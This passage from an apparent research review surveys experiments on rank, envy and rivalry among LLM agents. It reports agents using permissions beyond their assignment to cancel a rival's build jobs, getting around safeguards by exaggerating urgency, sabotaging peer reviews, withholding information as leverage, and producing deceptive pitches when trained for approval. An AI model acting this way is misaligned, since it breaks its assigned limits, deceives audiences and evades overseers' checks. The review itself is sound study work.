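- Role names such as "king" can suggest the answer, so the agent acts out a familiar story instead of responding to its actual powers.
- A model that recognises the experiment may reproduce the published result.
- When one model plays every part, the copies share its preferences, and their agreement about who should lead may come from the model and not from their interaction.
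- With few runs, a leader who emerged by luck can look like a general pattern.
- When the protocol contains the outcome, a hierarchy shows only that the agents followed the rules.

Barkett's prompts, which assigned titles and stated whose judgment took precedence, have the first and last of these problems. Ji and colleagues' simulated village relied mostly on one model, and its prompts told each agent which principles to decide by.

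*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (Auber, 2026) reports a hierarchy that is a particularly clear example of an outcome built into the experiment's design. LLM agents each drew on one square of a shared canvas, with no goal. Without constraints, 25 agents produced unrelated drawings. Auber reports the first signs of unequal attention after limiting how much the agents could describe. A "proto-hierarchy" became fully visible only after the agents had to predict the canvas, could see a ranking of who predicted best and preferentially imitated others. By then, the experiment had supplied both a ranking and a reason to follow it. Auber calls the results preliminary.

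Removing a confound doesn't always change the result, though. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) let one agent, the "king", draw last and without limit from a resource it shared with "peasants". The researchers reran one version of the game with neutral names. In all five runs with each model, GPT-4o-mini still exhausted the resource in about one round and GPT-4o still sustained it for 12. The agent's powers and the model playing it evidently mattered more than the word "king".

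### A year on Chirper

In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world of LLM agents, communication, reciprocity and resource exchange appeared under all experimental conditions, but hierarchy and division of labour varied a lot between conditions. This suggests that agents don't need human steering to develop social structure, but don't always form ranks either.

The longest record comes from Chirper.ai, a site resembling X on which language models run every account. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024. A few agents had far more followers than the rest, and 42.8% of follow links were mutual, about the same share as in human networks. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow a similar agent as a random one. The similarity between connected agents also rose about sixfold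 over a year. It rose even among the 4,805 agents that had started without a written personality.

*Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) explains that people created the accounts on Chirper and wrote the self-descriptions, then watched. The platform also shaped behaviour. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Chirper offered agents a small set of accounts to follow or posts to like, and that it moved from OpenAI's models to open-source ones around July 2023. A change of model could make all the agents write more alike without any of them influencing another, whether or not they had a written personality. Hashemi and Macy describe their work as descriptive rather than causal, and report an unexplained spike in agents with 10 to 25 connections.

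Agents on Chirper seem to form social networks without people prompting each post. The evidence for hierarchy is weaker, because a skewed distribution of followers doesn't show that the same agents remained the most followed over time.

### Tests a sceptic should accept

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) offers a good model for future experiments, although it studied factions rather than ranks. The researchers put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families in two games, one where the agents had to agree on a leader and one where they had to vote members out. The agents won or lost as a group, so no agent gained by favouring its own family. The researchers hid the family labels, showed the true ones, shuffled them or replaced them with colours, and ran each configuration 50 times.

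They then scored how closely the groups that formed matched the labels, from about 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In the voting-out game, with nine agents split evenly among model families, the score was 0.04 without labels, 0.76 with true labels and 0.69 with shuffled ones. The factions therefore followed the labels, not the underlying models. Across all experiments, factions appeared in all 24 configurations with true or shuffled labels and in none of the 12 without labels.

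Shuffling shows that a label matters but not why. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) finds that conformity better explains apparent loyalty to a group. Agents copied behaviour they had observed and extended it to strangers with the same label, unless they could track each individual's reputation.

Researchers could use the same design to study rank by giving agents from several model families tags such as "senior" and "junior", then shuffling the tags. If agents defer to whichever model is tagged "senior", the tag is causing the deference, but if they keep deferring to the same models, the cause is more likely to be ability or style. A hierarchy that forms without tags, among agents that can recognise one another, would be much better evidence of emergence.

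A null model is also essential, because chance often produces a linear hierarchy in a small group. If a coin toss decides who dominates each pair, three agents will form a linear hierarchy 75% of the time. For six agents, the figure is 720/32,768, or about 2%. In Rachum and colleagues' experiment with reinforcement learners, 93% of the distinct orders among six agents were linear, so a sceptic should accept that chance didn't produce them.

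Many runs are also necessary. If an outcome occurs in five runs out of five, the one-sided 95% confidence bound still allows a true rate as low as 55%. With 50 out of 50, the bound rises to 94%. Repeated runs also help to show whether a leader was lucky or belongs to a favoured model family. A lucky leader should change from run to run, while a favoured family should keep leading even after researchers shuffle names, tags and speaking order.

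## Whether agents value rank that pays nothing

An operator can end rivalry among agents by removing the prizes that rank brings, such as the next job or a larger computing budget, unless the agents value rank for its own sake. The view that models learned status behaviour from human text allows for this preference. The incentive and accumulation views explain rivalry without it, and sceptics expect any apparent case to come from the prompt. Neither sabotage under rank-based rewards nor deals made to win a paid office can settle the question, because in both cases rank also brings a reward.

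### A choice between two payoffs

Suppose an agent must choose how to divide points between itself and a peer. It can take 5 and give the peer 7, or take 4 and give the peer 2. The second option leaves both with fewer points, and the gap between them is two points either way, so a general dislike of inequality gives no reason to choose it. The agent gains only in rank, moving from two points behind the peer to two ahead. An agent that chooses the second option for this reason values rank enough to give up a point for it.

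Such an agent may dislike being behind, enjoy being ahead, or both. A standard formula in economics, which *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) applies to pairs of players, helps to separate these motives:

U = own points − α × (points behind) − β × (points ahead)

Here α measures envy and β measures guilt about having more. β is normally zero or more, but a negative β can represent an agent that enjoys leading. The first option is then worth 5 − 2α and the second 4 − 2β, so the agent prefers the second if α − β is more than 1/2. Changing one option at a time isolates each motive.

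| First option (own, peer) | Second option (own, peer) | Agent prefers the second if | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 7 | 4, 2 | α − β > 1/2 | Envy, enjoyment of leading, or both |
| 5, 7 | 4, 4 | α > 1/2 | Envy |
| 5, 5 | 4, 2 | β < −1/2 | Enjoyment of leading |

People usually show more envy than guilt. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found the reverse in Google's Gemma, with an envy parameter (α) of 0.454 and a guilt parameter (β) of 0.542. The estimates come from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Gemma accepted any positive offer. With these values of α and β, the first option in the example is worth about 4.1 and the second about 2.9, so Gemma should let its peer have the 7 points.

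### Eight models and four options

In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) gave eight models a choice very close to this one. Each model first chose one of four options. It was then told that it was ahead of or behind another model, by a small or large margin, and could change its choice. Finally, it saw an option that the other model had supposedly picked, and could change again. The 56 pairings and 16 combinations of standing and peer choice made 896 conversations for each of three sets of options. Two of the sets were as follows.

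| Option | First set (own, peer) | Lead | Second set (own, peer) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7 | −2 | 5, 7 | −2 |
| B | 4, 2 | +2 | 4, 1 | +3 |
| C | 1, −1 | +2 | 2, −2 | +4 |
| D | −3, −5 | +2 | −1, −6 | +5 |

Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe the first set as having a constant gap, so that relative standing shouldn't affect the choice, and the second as one where more points also bring a bigger lead. The printed numbers don't match either description. In the first set, moving from A to B puts the model ahead, and in the second, the model's lead grows as its own points fall. Both sets therefore test rank better than their descriptions suggest.

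Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B throughout the first set, whatever they learned about their standing, and kept choosing it in the second. They gave up one point to be ahead but didn't give up two more to extend the lead from 3 to 4. This looks like a preference for being ahead rather than for the biggest lead. However, B is also the natural compromise among four options, and one reason Claude gave for choosing B was that it avoided both extremes.

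The other models varied widely. Grok 3 Mini mostly maximised its own points. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched between options depending on what the peer had done. Llama 4 Maverick became more aggressive when it was behind, and in the second set it chose options that greatly reduced the peer's points even when they also reduced its own. Mistral Small consistently chose B in the first set and justified the choice as fair. Ramamoorthy and colleagues classify Mistral as the most cooperative and report the lowest envy scores for it, although their formulas would give Mistral and Claude the same scores for the same choices.

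One of the paper's main examples of envy is probably something else. After seeing its peer make an aggressive move, a Qwen model switched from option A to option C and lost four points by doing so. Option B would have given it the same lead with a loss of only one point. A model acting only to gain rank would have chosen B, so Qwen was either retaliating or calculating badly.

The setting also encouraged competition. The system prompt described a 100-point evaluation, and Claude called a modest advantage "reasonable in a competitive evaluation" in its explanation. A model might give up a point because it assumes that whoever scores higher passes the test. Its choice would then reflect its understanding of the task more than any desire to beat another model.

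Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave models questionnaires about envy, with items such as finding it "hard to bear" that another model is more intelligent. Average ratings ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 out of 7. But Grok 3 Mini, which mostly ignored rank in the game, gave some of the highest ratings. Models will evidently express envy when a questionnaire prompts them to, but this is poor evidence of what they would give up for higher rank.

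### Debates with a threat of removal

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, compared the same kinds of debate with and without a reason to compete. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) discussed a task over several rounds. In the competitive version, the researchers used a prompt to tell the models that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would "receive no benefits and will be removed from the platform", but still instructed them to put the task first.

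Another model rated the answers for boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery, and Ma and colleagues combined these ratings into an over-competition score. They also tried adding a fair judge that commented on the quality of each proposal after every round.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | Survival prompt | Survival prompt and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
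| Finding facts | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Research proposals | Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Research proposals | Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays | Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Persuasive essays | Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The survival prompt more than quadrupled over-competition on the two open-ended tasks. The increase was mostly in boasting, followed by inflammatory language and aggression. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 boasted most, while Claude Opus 4 was the most inflammatory. Factuality fell by about half or more.

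The effect on accuracy is less clear. Accuracy fell by only four percentage points in the fact-finding task, and the fair judge then halved it, even though the judge made the agents less competitive. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge discouraged the speculative guesses needed for a difficult search. Rivalry therefore can't be the only influence on the group's performance.

Without the survival prompt, the models hardly competed, apart from a little boasting. This is fairly good evidence that these models don't turn a discussion into a contest unprompted. It is weaker evidence that they don't value rank, because the ordinary debate had no winner and so offered little rank to gain. The competitive version can't show that they value rank for its own sake either, because winning meant survival, and boasting to an evaluator is a plausible way to follow a prompt that says only one proposal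 can win. Neither version tested a debate in which the evaluator names a winner but winning has no other consequence.

Pressure to survive doesn't always have this effect. *The Energy Society* (2026) contrasts Ma and colleagues' result with a simulated society in which survival incentives and scarce resources led to more cooperation.

Asking the agents why they competed doesn't help much. After each debate, Ma and colleagues told every agent once that it had won and once that it had lost, and each time asked whether its over-competition was due to the rules or to itself. o3 attributed it to the rules in 7% of cases when told it had won and 86% when told it had lost. For Claude Opus 4, the share fell from 42% to 2%. The debate records were the same in both conditions, so these answers can't be reliable reports of motive.

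### Withholding help that costs nothing

An agent that cares about rank might refuse to help others even when helping is free. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested this with ten copies of one model working for 20 rounds. Each task was worth $10,000 to the agent that completed it and required four pieces of information, most of which started with other agents. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept its copy. All agents had instructions to maximise the group's revenue and cooperate. They could also see each agent's earnings on a board.

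A simple program that always asked, sent and submitted completed about 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, o3-mini 50% and the more capable o3 only 17%. Across eight models, general capability didn't predict performance.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could do the work. When software made every request and o3 only had to answer, output was 15% of the maximum. Partial withholding greatly reduces output in this setup. If an agent needs four pieces and each request has an independent 60% chance of an answer, it gets all four at the first attempt only 13% of the time.

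The same test is less convincing for o3-mini, which Yadav and colleagues also classify as uncooperative. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when software took over the requests, but it had answered 95% of requests in ordinary runs. It may have struggled with the number of requests rather than withheld answers on purpose.

Private notes written by o3 suggest that it was bargaining. About 39% of its notes contained language about withholding, leverage or putting its own tasks first, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". An agent that bargains wants something in return, whereas one that cares only about rank would refuse even a fair swap that helped a rival more.

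Yadav and colleagues then tried hiding the other agents' earnings and, separately, paying $1,000 for each piece shared.

| Model | Tasks: original / earnings hidden / sharing paid | Requests answered: original / earnings hidden / sharing paid |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 / 42 / 100 | 60% / 51% / 69% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 / 117 / 137 | 45% / 58% / 60% |
| o3-mini | 103 / 133 / 123 | 95% / 98% / 104% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 / 118 / 137 | 52% / 45% / 62% |
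| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 / 25 / 14 | 77% / 79% / 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 / 112 / 126 | 88% / 71% / 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 / 162 / 163 | 108% / 97% / 126% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 / 64 / 68 | 66% / 60% / 74% |

(Rates above 100% mean that agents also sent information nobody had requested.)

With earnings hidden, o3 completed slightly more tasks but answered fewer requests. If it had been withholding to stay ahead, it should have become more helpful. Rivalry is more plausible for GPT-5-mini, which completed about 50% more tasks and answered more requests. But the change that hid earnings also removed public system messages and each agent's record of its earlier thoughts, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of rank. The shorter prompt may have been easier to follow, which could explain why GPT-4.1-mini's output doubled even though it almost never mentioned withholding in its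 notes.

Paying the sender $1,000 for each piece nearly tripled o3's output. Each piece was a quarter of a completed task and worth an average of $2,500 to the recipient, so the recipient gained more than the sender. The increase is consistent with an agent that wants revenue, and would be surprising in one determined to stay ahead of whoever is asking. But it doesn't rule out a concern for rank in the whole group. The recipient's $2,500 raises the average for the nine other agents by only about $280, so the sender still gains relative to that average.

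Other experiments also find more self-interest than rivalry. In *CoopEval* (2026), models almost never gave competitiveness or dislike of inequality as reasons for their choices in social dilemmas. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* classified up to 94% of GPT-4o-mini's reasoning and 83% of o4-mini's as aiming to maximise the agent's own payoff rather than its advantage over others. Models' stated reasons may not be their real ones, but they give little support to the idea that models usually want to beat one another.

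### Giving agents a taste for power

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead told agents what to value. Their simulated town had 25 residents, all running on GPT-4o. Each resident worked at one of three factories and spent about one unit of cash a day to survive. Residents could also give each other cash or attack each other. A successful attacker removed the victim from the town and took everything the victim had.

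Residents were prompted to hold or reject one of ten basic human values. Those told to value power sought "control over resources, people, and outcomes". GPT-5 searched the logs for seven kinds of behaviour, including power-seeking, defined as pursuing more control or wealth than a resident needed to survive in the short term. The power prompt increased power-seeking and betrayal more than any other prompt did. Its correlation with betrayal was 0.87, compared with −0.87 for the prompt to reject power. The power prompt also correlated with cooperation (r = 0.67), perhaps because alliances are useful to residents who want control.

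This shows that a short instruction can produce a ruthless agent, but not that agents value rank. Zhang and colleagues say they changed only the residents' values and avoided role-play. However, their prompt presented the value as part of the resident's role and included an instruction, partly in capital letters, never to act out of character. More cash also made an attack more likely to succeed, so power had a practical benefit.

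The prompt to be benevolent was correlated with more flattery of residents who seemed rich or powerful (r = 0.79). One resident short of cash wrote to another, "Your strength inspires me." Simple obedience is a weaker explanation here, because the prompt asked only for care, loyalty and support. But a resident that will die without cash has a practical reason to please a rich one, so the flattery needn't reflect any respect for rank.

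Zhang and colleagues also measured the models' values without these instructions. On one questionnaire, GPT-4o rated power 3.2 out of 6, the lowest of the ten values. Mistral Medium rated power 3.6 out of 6 on the same questionnaire but 8.8 out of 10 on another, where power ranked second. How highly a model appears to value power can therefore depend on the questionnaire.

### An experiment that could settle it

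The models in these four experiments all date from 2025 or earlier. There seems to be no published test in which models released since mid-2026 must choose between their own payoff and rank that earns them nothing.

Recent studies of related questions suggest that a single choice between payoffs isn't enough to test whether agents value rank that pays nothing. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) compared models' answers on 15 standard tests of preferences with their behaviour in three social dilemmas. The answers didn't consistently predict behaviour in the dilemmas, but behaviour in one dilemma helped predict behaviour in the others. *Bias Cascade* (2026) tested whether making wealth visible changed how groups of eight agents behaved. The expected effect appeared in 30% of comparisons and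 the opposite effect in just over half. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* notes that models are unusually generous in hypothetical games, where giving costs them nothing.

A better experiment would therefore make points useful to the agents. Each agent could have a separate task, and each point would give it one more step to work on that task. An agent that chose 4 points for itself and 2 for the other agent over 5 and 7 would then have one step fewer for its task. The prompt would state truthfully that nobody will use the comparison to select, reward or replace an agent. To separate envy from enjoyment of leading, the experiment would also include the choices between 5, 7 and 4, 4 and between 5, 5 and 4, 2. Another version would assign the second number to an unused account, to check whether the agent misreads the options or prefers small numbers in that column.

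A test of whether agents value rank should also measure the effect of wording, by keeping the agents' goal fixed and changing only words such as "teammate" and "rival". *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) is a useful starting point because its prompts describe the same public goods game as played with either teammates or rivals. But its competitive prompt also tells agents to maximise their own earnings, so it changes their goal as well as the description.

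If agents gave up steps only when the prompt called the peer a rival, they would be responding to the competitive wording. If they also gave up steps under neutral wording, but less often when they had to give up two or three instead of one, that would be good evidence that they value being ahead. Showing the result to other agents in half of the runs would then help to distinguish a desire for status from a private dislike of losing, because only status depends on what others think.

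## What agents do to rivals when rank is rewarded

Lazear's theory predicts that rewarding agents by rank will lead them to sabotage each other as well as work harder. A fair test needs agents that can harm a rival but can also succeed without doing so. It also needs a comparison condition in which each agent's reward depends only on its own score.

### Two agents on one build system

In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) had two copies of the same model each prepare a software release on a shared system. Each agent had its own pipeline, a series of automated jobs that had to pass by round 12, and both pipelines used one limited pool of machines. The instructions made each agent responsible only for its own pipeline, but the system's permissions were broader, as they often are in companies, and let either agent cancel or restart the other's jobs. Doing so could cut the rival's score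 from 100 to 0.

An agent with score Sᵢ, facing a rival with score Sⱼ, received the reward

R = (1 − λ)Sᵢ + λ(50 + (Sᵢ − Sⱼ)/2)

where λ is the weight on relative performance. At λ = 0 the agent earns its own score and has no reason to care about the rival's. At λ = 1 only the difference between the scores matters. Suppose an agent is going to score 0 and its rival 100. At λ = 1 its reward is 50 − 50 = 0. If it cancels the rival's job, both score 0 and its reward rises to 50. Finishing its own release would also have been worth 50, so sabotage and success pay equally, as in Lazear's model. The two rewards then always add up to 100, however much or little the agents produce. At lower values of λ, a point of one's own is worth 1 − λ/2 and a point off the rival's score only λ/2.

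Kanchi varied whether the reward was independent or competitive, whether the options shown to the agent included interfering with the rival's pipeline, and whether the prompt stated what interfering would achieve. The agents had the tools to interfere in every condition. Three models each played 52 episodes in each of the eight combinations. The table gives the number of episodes with interference.

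| Reward | Interference among the options | Payoff stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

These results support the theory's main claim. When the options included interference and the prompt stated its payoff, the three models interfered in 118 of 156 episodes under competitive reward and 9 of 156 under independent reward. Without a stated payoff, competition clearly increased interference only in Sonnet 4.5, and chance could explain the smaller increases in the other two. The agents' reasoning also suggests that the reward was the motive. When they interfered, they mentioned the reward formula or relative standing in 88% of cases and worked through the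 arithmetic in about half.

But in 312 episodes with competitive reward where interference wasn't listed as an option, no agent interfered, although doing so would have increased its reward just as much. Economic models usually assume that contestants know what they can do to each other. These agents had the tools but apparently didn't look for ways to use them against a rival. GLM-5 returned no text in about a third of its calls in these conditions, so some of its restraint may have been failure to respond. Listing the option with its payoff could hint at what the experimenter wants, but this can't fully explain the interference, because the same listing had little effect when the reward was independent.

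A more serious limitation is that one agent began each episode behind, and in 1,247 episodes that agent never finished its own release. Kanchi's simulations showed that a perfect player could finish by round 9 or 10, but in practice only sabotage helped the trailing agent. The experiment therefore shows that an agent with little chance of success may sabotage its rival. It doesn't show how an agent would divide its steps between work and sabotage if both were effective. Since it compared only independent and competitive rewards, it also doesn't show whether sabotage rises steadily with the reward for rank.

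### Models that refused

In a similar earlier test by Kanchi, two agents handled security incidents and competed for one slot that each needed to resolve its own incident. When the prompt listed the harmful action and its effect, Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 interfered in 9 of 10 episodes and DeepSeek in all 10. In 43 of the 44 episodes with interference, the agent interfered while waiting for the slot.

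The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 interfered in 0 of 100 episodes across the two settings. This total overstates the evidence, partly because 20 of those episodes didn't list the harmful action, and older models rarely interfered in that case either. Each new model also played only 10 episodes in the condition where Sonnet 4.5 interfered 9 times out of 10, so either one's true rate there could be as high as about 26%. The difference from the older models is still large. Sonnet 5.5 described sabotage as a "tempting shortcut" before rejecting it. Opus 5.5's lack of interference is harder to interpret because the model showed signs of suspecting a test.

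In the theory's terms, these models behave as if sabotage were very costly to them. When they refused, they usually said it would harm the other agent or be unfair (about 88% of refusals), and less often that the resource wasn't theirs to touch (28%). So they might be more willing to exceed their assignment where they see no victim. Kanchi also tested safeguards, which blocked all direct interference with the rival's work but couldn't stop an agent from getting ahead by exaggerating the urgency of its own.

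### Sabotage in a larger group

With only two agents, the saboteur gets the whole benefit of harming its rival. If Kanchi's formula compared each agent with the average of nine rivals, a saboteur that cut one rival from 100 to 0 would gain 50/9, or about 5.6, at λ = 1. In the contests that Riedl and colleagues analyse, an agent's chance of winning is its share of total output, so sabotaging each additional rival brings a larger benefit. Among ten equal agents, eliminating one rival raises an agent's chance from 10% to 11%, while eliminating the last one raises it from 50% to 100%. In a large group, sabotage should therefore mainly benefit an agent that can harm many rivals with little effort.

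In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a scientific conference with a larger group of 50 language model agents that wrote papers and reviewed one another's. The conference accepted the top 27% by score. A reviewer could mark a competitor's paper two steps lower than it deserved, at a 1% risk of an audit that would bar the reviewer from submitting for two rounds. One rule let every agent submit three papers per round, while another based the limit on past scores, so a low mark also reduced how many papers a competitor could submit later.

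| Reviewer | Sabotage with equal limits | Sabotage with limits based on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Program that maximises its own acceptances | 10% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12% | 20% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 13% | 11% |

The models sabotaged about as often as the program when there was little to gain, but their sabotage increased far less than the program's when there was more to gain. The comparison is rough because the program played in a larger conference, with 100 agents in each research area. Still, it suggests that economic theory may be better at predicting whether these agents sabotage than how much they do it.

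In the same experiment, agents' own payoffs didn't explain all of the sabotage. Some agents belonged to groups of five whose members had agreed to favour one another's papers. DeepSeek agents in these groups marked down outsiders in 75% to 80% of cases, partly because they were instructed to maximise the group's acceptances. When Li and colleagues told them to count only their own papers, they still marked down outsiders in 39% of cases, compared with 12% for reviewers outside the groups. The program showed no such difference under the same instruction.

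### Winning by misleading the audience

An agent can also come first by deceiving whoever judges the contest. When an agent lies about its own product, much of the harm falls on the audience. This isn't sabotage in Lazear's sense, because it doesn't reduce a rival's output. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied whether training a model to win approval would make it lie more.

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post based on real source material. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model to produce messages like the winners. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked messages from before and after training for false claims and other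 harmful content.

Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In elections, vote share rose by 4.9%, disinformation by 22.3% and populist rhetoric by 12.5%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5%, disinformation by 188.6% and encouragement of harmful behaviour by 16.3%. These increases occurred even though the prompts told the models to be truthful.

The gains and the harms are measured on different scales. A 6.3% gain means the trained model won 56.3% of its contests against the untrained one, where 50% would be a tie. The 14.0% figure for harm is a relative increase in a very small number. Some headline pairs of gain and harm also combine results from different models or training methods. For instance, the version of Llama that gained 6.3% in sales made only 5.7% more false claims. The table pairs each gain with the harm from the same model, using text feedback throughout.

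| Task | Model | Contests won against untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

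Each test covered 1,024 items, so the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing means about 27 misleading pitches instead of 23. GPT-4o checked each set three times, and in two of those checks it found the same rate before and after training, so the sales result is weak evidence of harm. Qwen's social media result is much stronger, with about 49 false posts instead of 17, but Llama's false posts became less common. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and education instead of by biography, false sales claims and populism still increased on average, but election disinformation didn't.

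The gains in persuasion seem to carry over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But the experiment can't show that rivalry caused the dishonesty, because no version of it rewarded a message for its own rating instead of for beating another message. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), training bargaining agents to maximise their own gains also made them more deceptive. Lying may increase whenever it is rewarded and the other side can't check, whether or not agents are ranked against each other.

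Agents may also lie more without being retrained. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents bid for contracts from a client that couldn't verify their abilities. After one session, an agent could rewrite its own strategy. When deception was allowed, rewriting raised Qwen3-Max's win rate from 12% to 56%, and its bids contained more lies. Lying had little room to become more common, however, because all six models already lied in at least 84% of their one-shot bids, even when the prompt didn't mention deception.

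### A contest that the least harmful agents won

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) found that harmful behaviour was associated with losing. Ten models competed for karma in a simulated Reddit. In each round, every agent read about a news event and chose a meme and a forum to post it in. Some memes were hateful, advocated violence or presented false claims as fact. The agents could see a live leaderboard and were warned in their prompt that offensive memes had a 30% chance of removal, with a karma penalty.

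| Final place | Model | Karma | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-235B | 74,309 | 21.7% |
| 2 | GPT-5.1 | 71,752 | 21.7% |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68,781 | 23.3% |
| 9 | Gemma 3 12B | 39,939 | 87.5% |
| 10 | Gemma 3 27B | 32,465 | 91.7% |

The scoring rules made this outcome likely. A meme with a base score of b earned 6b in the right forum, but a harmful one lost 4b if the moderators removed it. Its expected value was therefore

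0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b

Harmful memes had a slightly higher average base score than good harmless ones (850 against 757), but a harmful post was worth less karma on average (2,550 against 4,542). Sakib and colleagues calculate that, for a typical event, a harmful post would be the better choice only if the chance of removal were below about 9%. The tournament shows that agents do better when they avoid a losing strategy, but it doesn't show that competition favours ethical agents in general.

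It is more surprising that the agents chose harmful memes so often, because nine of the ten would have earned more by replacing them with harmless ones. In separate runs with single agents, neither urging the models to maximise karma nor raising the karma target increased harmful choices. Adding a rule that would eliminate an agent for doing badly increased harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%. Raising the chance of removal from 30% to 50% didn't reduce them. The models therefore responded to the threat of elimination but not much to the expected payoff.

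Sakib and colleagues also conclude that punishment failed as a deterrent, because agents chose harmful memes 63.3% of the time after a removal and 34.5% after a round without one. But this comparison pools the agents, and those that post the most harmful memes also have the most posts removed. If one agent chose harmful memes 90% of the time and another 20%, regardless of removals, a 30% removal rate for harmful posts would produce a combined rate of 77% after a removal and 51% otherwise. To show whether punishment worked, the comparison would have to follow each agent separately.

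### Why harm paid in one contest and not the other

El and Zou trained their models on the pitches that simulated customers preferred, whether or not they were true. The customers couldn't see the product description, and nobody penalised false claims. In *MemeEconomy*, harmful posts carried a known penalty that made them earn less than harmless ones. Nobody retrained the models on the results, but retraining them on the most successful posts would probably have made them less harmful. If moderators had removed only 5% of harmful posts, the same training might well have made the models more harmful. Similarly, an operator who keeps only the top-scoring agents may reward inflated confidence if nobody checks the answers.

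Neither contest tested sabotage well. In one, a pitch could beat its rival only by being more attractive. In the other, two agents that posted in the same forum each lost 30% of their karma for that round, but they chose forums at the same time, so they couldn't easily target each other.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of penalties for harm, because it varied them within a single market. Language model merchants wrote product listings and could invent features to attract buyers. They rarely did so when they sold something distinctive, but fabrication rose sharply when many sellers offered the same products. Even when the merchants were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were false. One version of the market had no penalty for lying, while in another, customer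 complaints lowered a merchant's reputation, which reduced its sales.

The penalty alone barely changed the merchants' behaviour. They became more honest only when they also received a note after each fall in their reputation score, telling them to reconsider what might have caused it. The note did not mention honesty. Fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that lied most, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, by 17 points in GPT-4.1-mini, and by 34 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash. A generic note at the same moments had no effect. However, no merchant received the specific note without having lost reputation, so that note might have worked even without a real loss.

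Kanchi's agents also responded much more to a payoff when the prompt drew attention to it, so an incentive may have little effect, good or bad, until an agent connects it to a particular action.

### Finding the point at which rivalry turns harmful

A better experiment would combine Kanchi's reward formula with a penalty like the one in *MemeEconomy*. Suppose interference with a rival would cut its score from 100 to 0, and a monitor catches it with probability p. If caught, the agent pays a fine F and the rival recovers. Interference then pays only if

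(1 − p) × 50λ > pF, or p < 50λ/(50λ + F)

With a fine of 50, sabotage stops benefiting the agent when the detection rate p reaches 1/2 if λ = 1, or 1/3 if λ = 1/2. An experimenter could vary λ and p separately to see whether behaviour changes near these thresholds. Both agents would need a realistic chance of finishing their own work, so that sabotage was not a last resort. The prompt would also have to describe harmless and harmful actions in equally neutral terms.

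If sabotage fell sharply once it became unprofitable, operators could prevent it with better detection or larger fines. If it rose with λ but hardly responded to p, as *MemeEconomy* suggests it might, they would do better to stop rewarding rank. If it depended mostly on whether agents were offered interference as an option, redesigning the interface might help more than changing the reward.

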